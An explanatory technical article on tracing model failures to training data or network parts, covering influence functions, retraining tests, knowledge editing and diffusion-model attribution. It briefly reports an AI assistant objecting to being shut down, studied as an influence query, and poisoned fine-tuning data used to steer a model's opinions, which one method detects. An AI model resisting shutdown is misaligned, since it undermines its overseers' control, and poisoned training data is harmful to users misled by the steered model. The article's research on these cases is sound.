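# Attributing model failures to training data and architecture, and correcting them by targeted edits

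## Tracing a failure to its cause and repairing it: the basic ideas

Failure attribution is the search for what caused a machine learning model's mistake. The cause may be some of its training examples, a score used to guide its training, or a part of the network. Targeted repair is the attempt to remove the mistake with a small change, without rebuilding the model from scratch. Attribution matters for repair because a repair aimed at the wrong cause may do nothing, or may suppress the mistake in some cases and leave it in others. Much of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write text by predicting one short piece at a time.

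### One fault and the places it could come from

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, yet by April 2025 it had appeared in 22 scientific papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two unrelated accidents. When two articles from the 1950s were scanned, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, apparently because of a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

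To test whether language models had picked up the phrase, the three researchers gave each model snippets of the original articles to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. Based on public information about the models' training data, the researchers named Common Crawl, a vast archive of scraped web pages, as the most likely source. This inference is reasonable, but GPT-3 is also larger than GPT-2, and outsiders could not remove the offending pages and retrain GPT-3 to test this.

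Suppose that a chatbot uses the phrase in an answer today. The cause might be any of these:

- web pages in the bulk text of the first training stage, as Snoswell and colleagues suspect;
- an example answer from the much smaller set that developers use later to teach the model how to respond;
- a reward signal (a score that makes some outputs more likely than others) that happened to favour technical-sounding prose;
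- the design of the network, for instance the way it cuts words into pieces;
- a component of the trained network that raises the probability of "electron" after "vegetative";
- a document that the chatbot retrieved by web search while it was answering.

Several of these can be true at once. A group of neurons may produce the phrase, and a web page may be the reason they do. But the repairs differ. Cleaning the training data will not help if the search engine keeps returning a page that contains the error.

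### The stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers train it in stages. The order is easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI published along with the finished weights. The stages below follow *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), and the token counts are for the larger model, which has 32 billion weights.

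| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict the next token on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other text. |
| Mid-training | The same kind of prediction continues on 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. |
| Long-context extension | A further 100 billion tokens, with many long documents, accustom the model to long inputs. |
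| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | The model trains on prompts paired with the responses it should give. |
| Preference training (DPO) | The model trains on pairs of responses and comes to favour the one marked as accepted. |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | The model writes its own responses, and a reward signal makes the high-scoring ones more likely. |

In the last stage, the reward often comes from an automatic check. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on prompts with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems. Training for Olmo 3, the next generation, extended the method to code and general chat, where some rewards don't come from an automatic check.

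The late stages of training use far less data than pretraining. For the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data, 34 billion of mid-training data, and 1.6 billion for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together, or roughly one token in 2,900. Yet these last three stages have the most influence on how a chatbot treats its user, so a fault in how it does so may come from a very small part of the data. The stages also overlap. The Olmo 3 developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in mid-training, so a habit that looks like a product of fine-tuning can come from earlier training.

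### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list up through a stack of layers, from 12 to more than 100 of them according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). A layer has two kinds of parts. Its attention heads gather information from earlier positions in the text and write it to the current position, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. Its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) then processes each position separately; the units in this block are the neurons. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the whole step as a sum:

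$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the list of numbers for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention heads add, and $f_i^l$ is what the MLP block adds. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Because each part adds its output to a running total, a researcher can remove a single term from the sum, which is called ablation, and see how the answer changes.

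### Adapters

Fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, but it need not. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced an adapter that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by an AI company of when the method works, each weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, with $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The saving is large. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers; with $r = 4$, the matrices $B$ and $A$ together hold 98,304. Hu and colleagues cut the file that they had to store for each adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training also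 needs much less memory, because the computer keeps no record of updates for the frozen weights.

$B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original, and subtracting the trained addition restores the original. An adapter is therefore convenient for diagnosis as well as repair. If a fault persists after the developer removes the adapter, the base model already had it. Thinking Machines found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at $r = 1$, but performed worse when the dataset exceeded their capacity.

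### Three claims that the word "cause" can cover

Calling a training text the cause of an output can mean that the text resembles the output, that the output would change if the text were missing from the training data, or that nothing else could have produced the output. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence.

Training text that resembles a model's response is easy to find. OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, takes a response from an OLMo model and finds word-for-word matches in the full training data within about 4.5 seconds. Its developers warn users not to assume that the matching documents had a causal effect on the response. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction in other terms, between corroborative sources, which support what the model wrote,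 and contributive sources, which influenced the model to write it. A corroborative source need not be in the training data.

The passages that state a fact can differ from those that most affect a model's answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) gave a model with 8 billion weights factual prompts, such as one asking for the country of Carleton College, and searched for the responsible passages by keyword and by a method that estimates influence. They then trained the model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact. The influence method was better at finding passages that raised the probability, though many of these only reinforced a common name or the type of answer the question calls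 for. The gap between stating a fact and influencing the answer narrowed as models grew and trained for longer. Adding one step at the end of training is not the same as removing a passage from the start, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of what removal would do.

The third claim fails most often, because training data contain many similar examples. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) points out that removing one example from a cluster of similar ones may barely change a model, while removing the whole cluster changes it a good deal. If a hundred examples teach the same common fact, some methods of scoring single examples split the credit among them, and according to *Simfluence* (2023) all hundred can then rank below one unusual example that teaches something less important. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026)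 describes the opposite error, in which two near-duplicates each score highly and the sum of their scores overstates their combined effect. The nonsense phrase from the microscope papers also has more than one source. A developer who deleted the bad scans would still have the Iranian captions and abstracts in the archive, along with every page that had copied the phrase from either source. A small effect from deleting one document is therefore weak evidence that the document played no part.

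### Why retraining is the reference test

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given a different weight. Retraining without the example shows the change directly, and researchers judge other methods by how closely they agree with it.

Even so, a single retrained model is weak evidence. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data can give different outputs, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) stresses. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) concludes that a dataset determines a distribution of possible models, and that attribution should measure how removing an example shifts that distribution. Measuring the shift takes many runs. For *LoRIF* (2026),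 researchers tested the effect of removing each of 50 examples, one at a time, from GPT2-small's training set of 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 random starting points, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models with one example missing, keeping the starting weights and data order the same within each group, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

Repeated retraining is not feasible at full scale. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that one run through all the training stages of Olmo 3, their 32-billion-weight reasoning model, takes about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs and costs $2.75 million at market rates. At that price, 2,550 runs would cost about $7 billion. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) also notes that removing a single example from billions is unlikely to make a measurable difference. Researchers therefore remove whole groups, work with small models, or use estimates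 such as influence functions, which predict the effect of slightly changing one example's weight. They can also rerun only the late stages. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning took about 9 of Olmo 3's 56 days, including repeated runs to choose settings, so experimental confirmation is much more common for faults in fine-tuning data than for faults in pretraining text.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats attribution to data and attribution to components as versions of one problem, with the same basic technique of changing something and measuring the result. Testing components takes less computation, because switching off an attention head requires no retraining. However, this shows only what the finished network uses, not which data made it that way.

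### The possible repairs

A developer with a diagnosis can do one of the following:

- filter out the suspect training data, relabel them or rewrite them, and then retrain;
- retrain an adapter, or take it off;
- ablate a component, or edit its weights so that one fact or behaviour changes;
- correct or replace the source that the model reads at answer time;
- add an instruction to the prompt;
- roll back to an earlier version of the model.

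An added instruction leaves the weights unchanged, so the fault may return whenever the instruction is missing or the model fails to follow it. A rollback is quick and dependable if the earlier version was sound, but it undoes the update's other improvements. Filtering can also remove too much. Snoswell and colleagues observe that a keyword filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would delete the articles that explain the error.

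Choosing which examples to change and choosing how to change them are separate problems. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, a model's habit of declining questions that have no reliable answer. In four open models, they used influence functions to pick 2.5% of the SFT data. They retrained the models separately after deleting those examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the instructions and rewriting the responses. Deletion and doubling had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as answers made the models abstain less. Both worked better than the same rewriting of randomly chosen examples, so the selection helped. This does not show that the original responses caused the behaviour, since deleting them changed so little. Rewriting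 adds new training content, which can correct a fault that came from elsewhere.

### Four tests of a repair

A repair should pass three tests. First, the fault should be gone when someone repeats the input that exposed it. A repair can pass this test and still be shallow, so the fault should also stay away when the input is reworded and in related questions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, give the example that if a model is edited to name a new US president, its answer to who the First Lady is should change too. Third, the repair should leave intact the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts and its general abilities, including the ability to write without repeating itself. For example, a chatbot that no longer produces the microscopy phrase should still be able to write about vegetative cells.

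A single repair can score very differently on these tests. When Zhang and colleagues inserted recent facts into a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model with ROME, a method that edits weights directly, the edits succeeded 97% of the time. But the model scored 55% on questions that depended on the new facts, and it kept its original answer to only 55% of questions that the edit should not have affected.

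The last test is whether the repair survives further training or further edits, since developers usually keep changing a model. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts into several models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks, in 254 configurations. In one, 1,000 edits to a Llama 2 model had a success rate of 93%, which fell to 50% after the researchers trained an adapter on unrelated commonsense questions. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) offers a likely reason. Pretraining presents a fact in many wordings and probably spreads it over many layers, whereas an edit often relies on one wording and one place. That study found that edits lasted better when later fine-tuning left the edited layer unchanged, but Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the other layers erased more edits than fine-tuning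 all of them.

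## Estimating what a model would do without some of its training examples

Retraining a model once for every suspect example takes too much compute, so most attribution methods start from the trained model and estimate what retraining would have changed. The best known is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation could change an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to trace a model's predictions to its training examples.

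### Deriving the influence function

Training searches for the parameters $\theta$ (another name for the model's weights) that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ is a number that is large when the model does badly on example $z$. With $n$ training examples, the result is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta R(\theta), \qquad R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

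Two kinds of derivative describe the loss near a given setting of the parameters. The gradient, written $\nabla L$, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian is a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes, and $H$ denotes the Hessian of the average loss. The Hessian measures curvature. Where curvature is high, a small step away from the minimum raises the loss steeply.

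Koh and Liang give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training now minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$, and follow the optimum as it moves to a new place, $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$0 = \nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon)$$

If $\epsilon$ is tiny, the new optimum lies close to the old one, and straight lines drawn from the old optimum approximate both gradients well. Writing $\Delta$ for the move $\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$, this gives

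$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + \left[ H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta) \right] \Delta$$

The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero, because $\hat\theta$ minimised the original loss. The $\epsilon$ inside the bracket multiplies $\Delta$, which is itself about as small as $\epsilon$, so their product is negligible. What remains is

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

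In words, the extra weight moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on $z$, and moves them less where the average loss curves steeply. To find the effect on a test example, multiply by the gradient of the test loss:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Deleting $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$. If this is positive, the test loss would rise without $z$, so $z$ was helping.

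### Removing the 10 from 1, 2, 3 and 10

Suppose the model is one number, $\theta$, the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each example $x$ is the squared error $(\theta - x)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2, so the true effect of removing the 10 is to change $\theta$ by $-2$.

At $\theta = 4$, the gradient of the loss on the 10 is $2(4 - 10) = -12$, and the Hessian of the average loss is 2. Adding weight $\epsilon$ to the 10 therefore changes the fit by $-\epsilon \times (-12)/2 = 6\epsilon$. Deleting the 10 means setting $\epsilon = -1/4$, so the influence function predicts that the fit will fall by 1.5, from 4 to 2.5.

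The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all four points, although only three remain. Each point adds 2 to the Hessian of the total loss, which is 8 for four points and 6 for three. Dividing $-12$ by 8 gives the influence estimate of $-1.5$, and dividing it by 6 gives the true change of $-2$. The calculation with 6 is a Newton step. It approximates the loss on the remaining points with a parabola that has the same slope and curvature at the current fit, then moves to the minimum of that parabola. The step is exact here because squared error is a parabola.

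Predicting a test loss adds another straight-line approximation. For a new observation of 1, the loss at $\theta = 4$ is 9 and its gradient is 6, so the formula predicts a change of $6 \times (-1.5) = -9$. The loss actually falls by 8, from 9 to 1. The straight-line approximation overstates the improvement, which partly cancels the error in $\theta$.

A Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every set of removed examples, whereas the influence function can use the same inverse for all of them. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) proposed a compromise that takes the Newton step for each example alone and adds up the results. In simple models such as logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, this only requires dividing each ordinary influence by $1 - h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, roughly its share of the total curvature.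 The 10 supplies 2 of the 8 units of curvature, so $h = 1/4$, and dividing its ordinary influence of $-1.5$ by $3/4$ gives exactly $-2$.

Rescaling only partly corrects the estimate when a group of examples is removed. Removing both the 3 and the 10 changes the mean by $-2.5$. Ordinary influences sum to $-1.25$ and rescaled ones to about $-1.67$, while a Newton step with the Hessian of the two remaining points is again exact. The two points interact strongly here because the model has only one parameter, so both affect the curvature in the same direction. With many parameters, different examples mostly affect the curvature in different directions, so adding up separate corrections is more accurate. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set in classification tasks on images, text and sound. The rescaled estimates were close to the results of retraining, while ordinary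 influence functions usually predicted too small a change. The shortfall grew as the number of examples fell relative to the number of parameters.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), by the same two researchers, explains the pattern mathematically for logistic regression on random data with $d$ parameters and $k$ randomly removed examples. When $d$ is much larger than $k$, its formulas imply that the influence function's error is roughly $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the Newton step's. The proof assumes that the number of training examples is far larger than both $d^2$ and $k^2$, and that the loss is convex, which means any local minimum is also a global one. Neural networks do not in general satisfy either condition.

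### Koh and Liang's experiments

Koh and Liang checked the influence function against actual deletion. They trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that it misclassified. They then deleted each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, retraining each time. The predicted and actual changes in the test loss matched closely. For a small neural network with about 2,600 parameters, which had not fully reached a minimum, the correlation over 100 deletions was still 0.86, but they retrained it from the finished parameters rather than from scratch.

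The researchers also planted faults to test whether influence estimates could locate them. In one test, a model predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the training data, 3 had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, which left 3 returns among 4 children, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. Inspecting the model's coefficients didn't reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. But when the researchers estimated each training patient's influence on the prediction for one misjudged child, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

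Koh and Liang tested the search for mislabelled examples on 4,147 emails marked as spam or legitimate. They flipped the labels of a random 10%, then simulated a person checking emails in descending order of self-influence, which is the estimated rise in the loss on an email if it were left out of the training set. A mislabelled email tends to score highly because a model trained on the other emails would tend to predict the opposite label. Checking in this order found the flipped labels sooner than checking by highest training loss or at random, and correcting them restored the model's accuracy after fewer checks.

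A third experiment gave stronger evidence that single training examples can cause errors. The researchers used influence to choose changes to one training image for a classifier of dogs and fish, then retrained the model. The changes were too small for a person to see. Using a separate attack for each test image, they flipped the prediction on 335 of 591 test images that the model had previously classified correctly. But they retrained only the top layer, on 1,800 images, so the experiment is weak evidence about a network that learns all its layers from billions of examples.

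### Fragile estimates in deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated the comparison with retraining on a range of neural networks. In a small network that classified iris flowers, where they could calculate the exact Hessian, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. On handwritten digits, the correlation fell from 0.87 for a small network to 0.22 for ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers. Each of those two figures comes from one test image and its 40 most influential training images, but the correlation also declined with depth in the iris networks.

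On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. The reference was unreliable there. When the researchers continued training on all the images, the loss on one of the test images changed by 0.68. Such drift could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph, so the low correlations don't show how much of the error came from the influence function.

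Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the mismatch into five parts. Most of it came from three differences between the estimate and ordinary retraining:

- Retraining from random parameters can end in a different minimum, while the estimate describes the surroundings of the current one.
- To make the Hessian invertible, practitioners add a small constant called damping, which keeps the estimated parameters near their present values.
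- Developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, so further training changes the model even if no example is missing.

The straight-line approximation and the inexact inverse made up the rest, and in most networks they were at least ten times smaller. Basu and colleagues retrained from the finished parameters in their main tests, so a different starting point cannot explain their low correlations, but damping and unfinished training might.

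What the estimate does match, according to Bae and colleagues, is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). This is the solution of a different training problem:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ are the parameters when training stopped, $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved from the current model's prediction, and $\lambda$ is the damping. With $\epsilon = -1/n$, the solution is a model that partly unlearns $z$ while its other predictions and its parameters change little.

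This is enough for finding mislabelled examples, and it avoids counting the effect of extra training as an effect of deletion. But it is only indirect evidence for diagnosing a fault, because a developer who plans to filter the data and retrain needs to know how the new model will behave, and the new model will not be held close to the old one.

### EK-FAC and TRAK

The other obstacle was the size of the Hessian, which has one row and one column for every parameter. Even for a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang used an iterative calculation to avoid writing it out, but this can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

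Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced the iteration with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the layers as independent and approximates the curvature $G$ of each layer by a product of two much smaller matrices:

$$G \approx A \otimes S, \qquad G^{-1} \approx A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$$

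$A$ summarises the layer's inputs, and $S$ summarises the gradients at its outputs. $\otimes$ means that every entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of the other. For the layer with a million weights, $A$ and $S$ together hold about two million numbers and can be inverted separately. The eigenvalue correction then uses data to re-estimate how strongly the loss curves along each direction that $A$ and $S$ define. Every query can then use the same factors.

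Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to a vision model with 300 million. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the dialogue but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Across their queries, influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that deleting a handful would rarely remove a behaviour.

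These passages are leads to test by experiment, not confirmed causes. The researchers validated the calculation against the PBRF but did not retrain the large models without the passages, and they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. They analysed the pretrained models, but the assistant that objected to shutdown had also been fine-tuned.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the computation in another way. It compresses each example's gradient into a short list of numbers by random projection, then treats the neural network as if it were a logistic regression on those lists, for which the influence formula takes little compute. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, note that TRAK needs only a few saved versions of the model. Other approaches avoid these gradient calculations, for example by training ensembles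 whose members each lack part of the data, or by comparing activations with a probe.

### Testing predictions by retraining on random subsets

Researchers now usually compare attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out perhaps 1% of the examples, and train a model on each subset. They record the output of interest, such as the loss on one test example, and use the attribution method to predict the same outputs. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists:

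$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left( [\hat f(w_i)]_{i=1}^{m},\ [f(w_i)]_{i=1}^{m} \right)$$

Here $w_i$ marks which examples are in subset $i$, $f$ is the actual output after training, $\hat f$ is the prediction, and $m$ is the number of subsets. A score of 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means they do no better than chance. Researchers often average the score over many test examples.

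The LDS compares ranks, so it ignores errors of scale. In the example with four numbers, the influence function gives exactly three quarters of the true change when any single point is removed, so it would order the four deletions perfectly even though every estimate is too small. When the LDS is high, the estimates can therefore indicate which removals matter more, but not whether any of them would remove a fault.

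### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, dispensed with the Hessian. Training is a long sequence of steps, each of which takes the current state $s_t$ and a batch of weighted examples and produces the next state $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w)$. If every step is smooth, the chain rule gives the exact derivative of the final output $f$ with respect to the weight of each training example:

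$$\nabla_w f = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}$$

The calculation starts from the test loss at the end of training and works backwards. At each step, it computes how a small change in the training state would have altered the final loss, and adds the contribution of the examples in that step's batch. Storing every intermediate state of a large model would take too much memory, so the computer stores a few and recalculates the others as needed.

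The derivative holds only for fixed initial parameters and a fixed data order, so it describes how one particular model would have turned out with different data. It does not describe a new model trained from another random start, though a developer could average the results over several runs. The training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the example weights do not make the derivative jump. Many standard training routines fail this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often meet it by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the method then cannot attribute anything to the data in those early steps.

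Under these conditions, MAGIC's predictions were very accurate. When the researchers removed random 1% subsets of the training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, against 0.25 for the best earlier method. On an adapter trained for Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, it scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. The choice of test may explain part of the gap, since the earlier methods aim to predict the average of many runs rather than the outcome of one. MAGIC's scores declined as the removed share rose to 20%, because it extrapolates linearly from the full dataset.

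MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test example, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one test example on the image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, while EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of test examples, while theirs stays roughly constant. Training Olmo 3 cost an estimated $2.75 million, so tracing one answer through the whole run would cost between $8 million and $14 million, even if MAGIC worked at that scale.

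*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to trace many outputs. One backward pass can process a weighted mixture of test losses and return the same mixture of their influence scores. Two methods, MAGE and SPELL, estimate the scores for every test example from a limited number of these mixtures, each of which also requires a forward pass through training. This works best when the test examples depend on similar training data. MAGE chooses mixtures to recover the influence scores, while SPELL chooses them to raise the LDS. Each did better at its own aim than existing alternatives, on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters. Like MAGIC, both depend on smooth training and fixed randomness.

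### When the training recipe defeats the calculation

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models trained from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic, written as worked examples, single facts, verbal procedures or snippets of code. The 200 test problems required addition followed by multiplication, an order that never appeared in the arithmetic training data.

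Tracing the whole training run failed because the derivative grew with each step backwards. In a model with 86 million parameters, it grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and over 30,518 steps this left 44.7% of the scores too large for the computer to represent. Capping the derivative made the scores usable, but their LDS was only about 0.2, close to chance. The researchers then traced short stretches of training from saved checkpoints. Stretches of 25 steps reached an LDS of 0.99, and in a model with 152 million parameters, stretches of 100 steps scored between 0.86 and 0.99.

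The result depended on how the training was set up. In the smaller model, a stretch of 400 steps scored $-0.08$, and one with much smaller batches scored 0.08. Batch size and number of steps changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Stronger damping in the optimizer, the rule that updates the parameters, stopped the model from learning the arithmetic at all. An exact derivative therefore does not guarantee a correct prediction, and each training setup needs to be checked separately by retraining.

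Even accurate rankings applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the correlation between rankings of the same blocks of text was at most 0.09. The pattern across kinds of data was more stable. Worked examples and single facts were more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%.

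As a result, the average score of these kinds of data was close to zero, even though removing the worked examples had a large effect. After continued training without them, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when the researchers removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples also shared the format of the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to lay out an answer. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Groups Don't Move as One* that when influences are summed, a total near zero can mean either that every example had a weak effect or that strong effects cancelled. They group examples with similar effects before combining them. This brought the estimates closer to the PBRF, but they did not compare the estimates with ordinary retraining.

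### Influence that changes from run to run

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) showed in *f-INE* that a small change in the order of training data can greatly change an example's influence score. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images had high influence when it came early and much lower influence when it came later. This happened with influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, a method that adds up the similarity of gradients during training.

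Which example matters more can depend on how its effect varies across training runs, not only on the average. Suppose that deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is the same, but a developer who can retrain only once should delete the first, while one who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second.

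Panda and colleagues therefore define influence as a statistical test, which compares the distribution of test loss across many models trained with an example to the distribution across many trained without it. The example is influential if the two distributions are easy to tell apart. Under their assumptions, a single number $\mu$ describes the difference, as the distance between the centers of two bell curves with standard deviation 1. If $\mu$ is near zero, ordinary training randomness would hide the example's effect.

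f-INE estimates $\mu$ from one training run, since the purpose is to avoid training hundreds of models. At each step, it compares how well the gradients of batches with and without the training example align with the gradient of the test example. Its scores were much more consistent across runs than those of the older methods. The estimate treats successive steps as nearly independent samples, which they are not, so f-INE uses differences between steps to reduce the dependence. On Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, it also found poisoned fine-tuning examples that steered the model's opinions. Examples planted to shift opinions should have a consistent effect, which makes them easier to detect than the many weak causes of an ordinary fault.

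### Finding the document behind a fact

Developers who find a false statement in a model's answer often want to know where it came from. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues named this problem fact tracing and built a benchmark for it, which counted a passage as correct if it stated the fact. A keyword search that didn't use the model found these passages more precisely than the attribution methods they tried. Chang and colleagues later found that the passages with the most effect on an answer are often not the ones that state the fact, so a low score on the benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that a method fails at attribution.

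*DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, set a harder test of searching for supporting documents. It used 3,537 fake encyclopaedia articles, so that the true source of each fact was known, along with decoys that covered the same topic but lacked the fact needed for the answer. The decoys make this a good test of whether a document supports an answer rather than merely sharing its subject. A ranking model trained for the task placed the source among its first ten results 52.2% of the time on average across nine language models, compared with 35.0% for the best ordinary search method. But a high rank, like a word-for-word match from OLMoTrace, does not show that the document influenced the answer.

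## Generated images that depend on no single training image

Ranking training examples is useful only if some of them affected the output. Dai and Gifford (2026) report in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* that when an image generator is trained on enough data, often no single example does. Removing any one training image, or every image of one person or by one artist, often barely changed a generated picture. They call this loss of individual influence "attribution decay". They built models from which they could remove an example's influence completely, whereas influence functions only estimate the effect of a removal.

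They studied diffusion models, the most common type of image generator. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new picture, it starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, usually adding a little fresh noise after each one. A text prompt may steer the process. If two models get the same noise and the same prompt, any difference between their pictures comes from the models.

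### Removing an image without retraining

In an ordinary diffusion model, every training image affects the same weights. Dai and Gifford instead built diffusion ensembles, sets of diffusion models trained separately on different parts of the data. At each step, the ensemble averages the models' predictions. To remove a training image's influence, the researchers switch off every model that trained on it, then generate the picture again from the same noise.

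Switching off these components must not remove any other image as well. The researchers therefore assign each image its own combination of components, and all the combinations have the same size. Four components are enough for six images:

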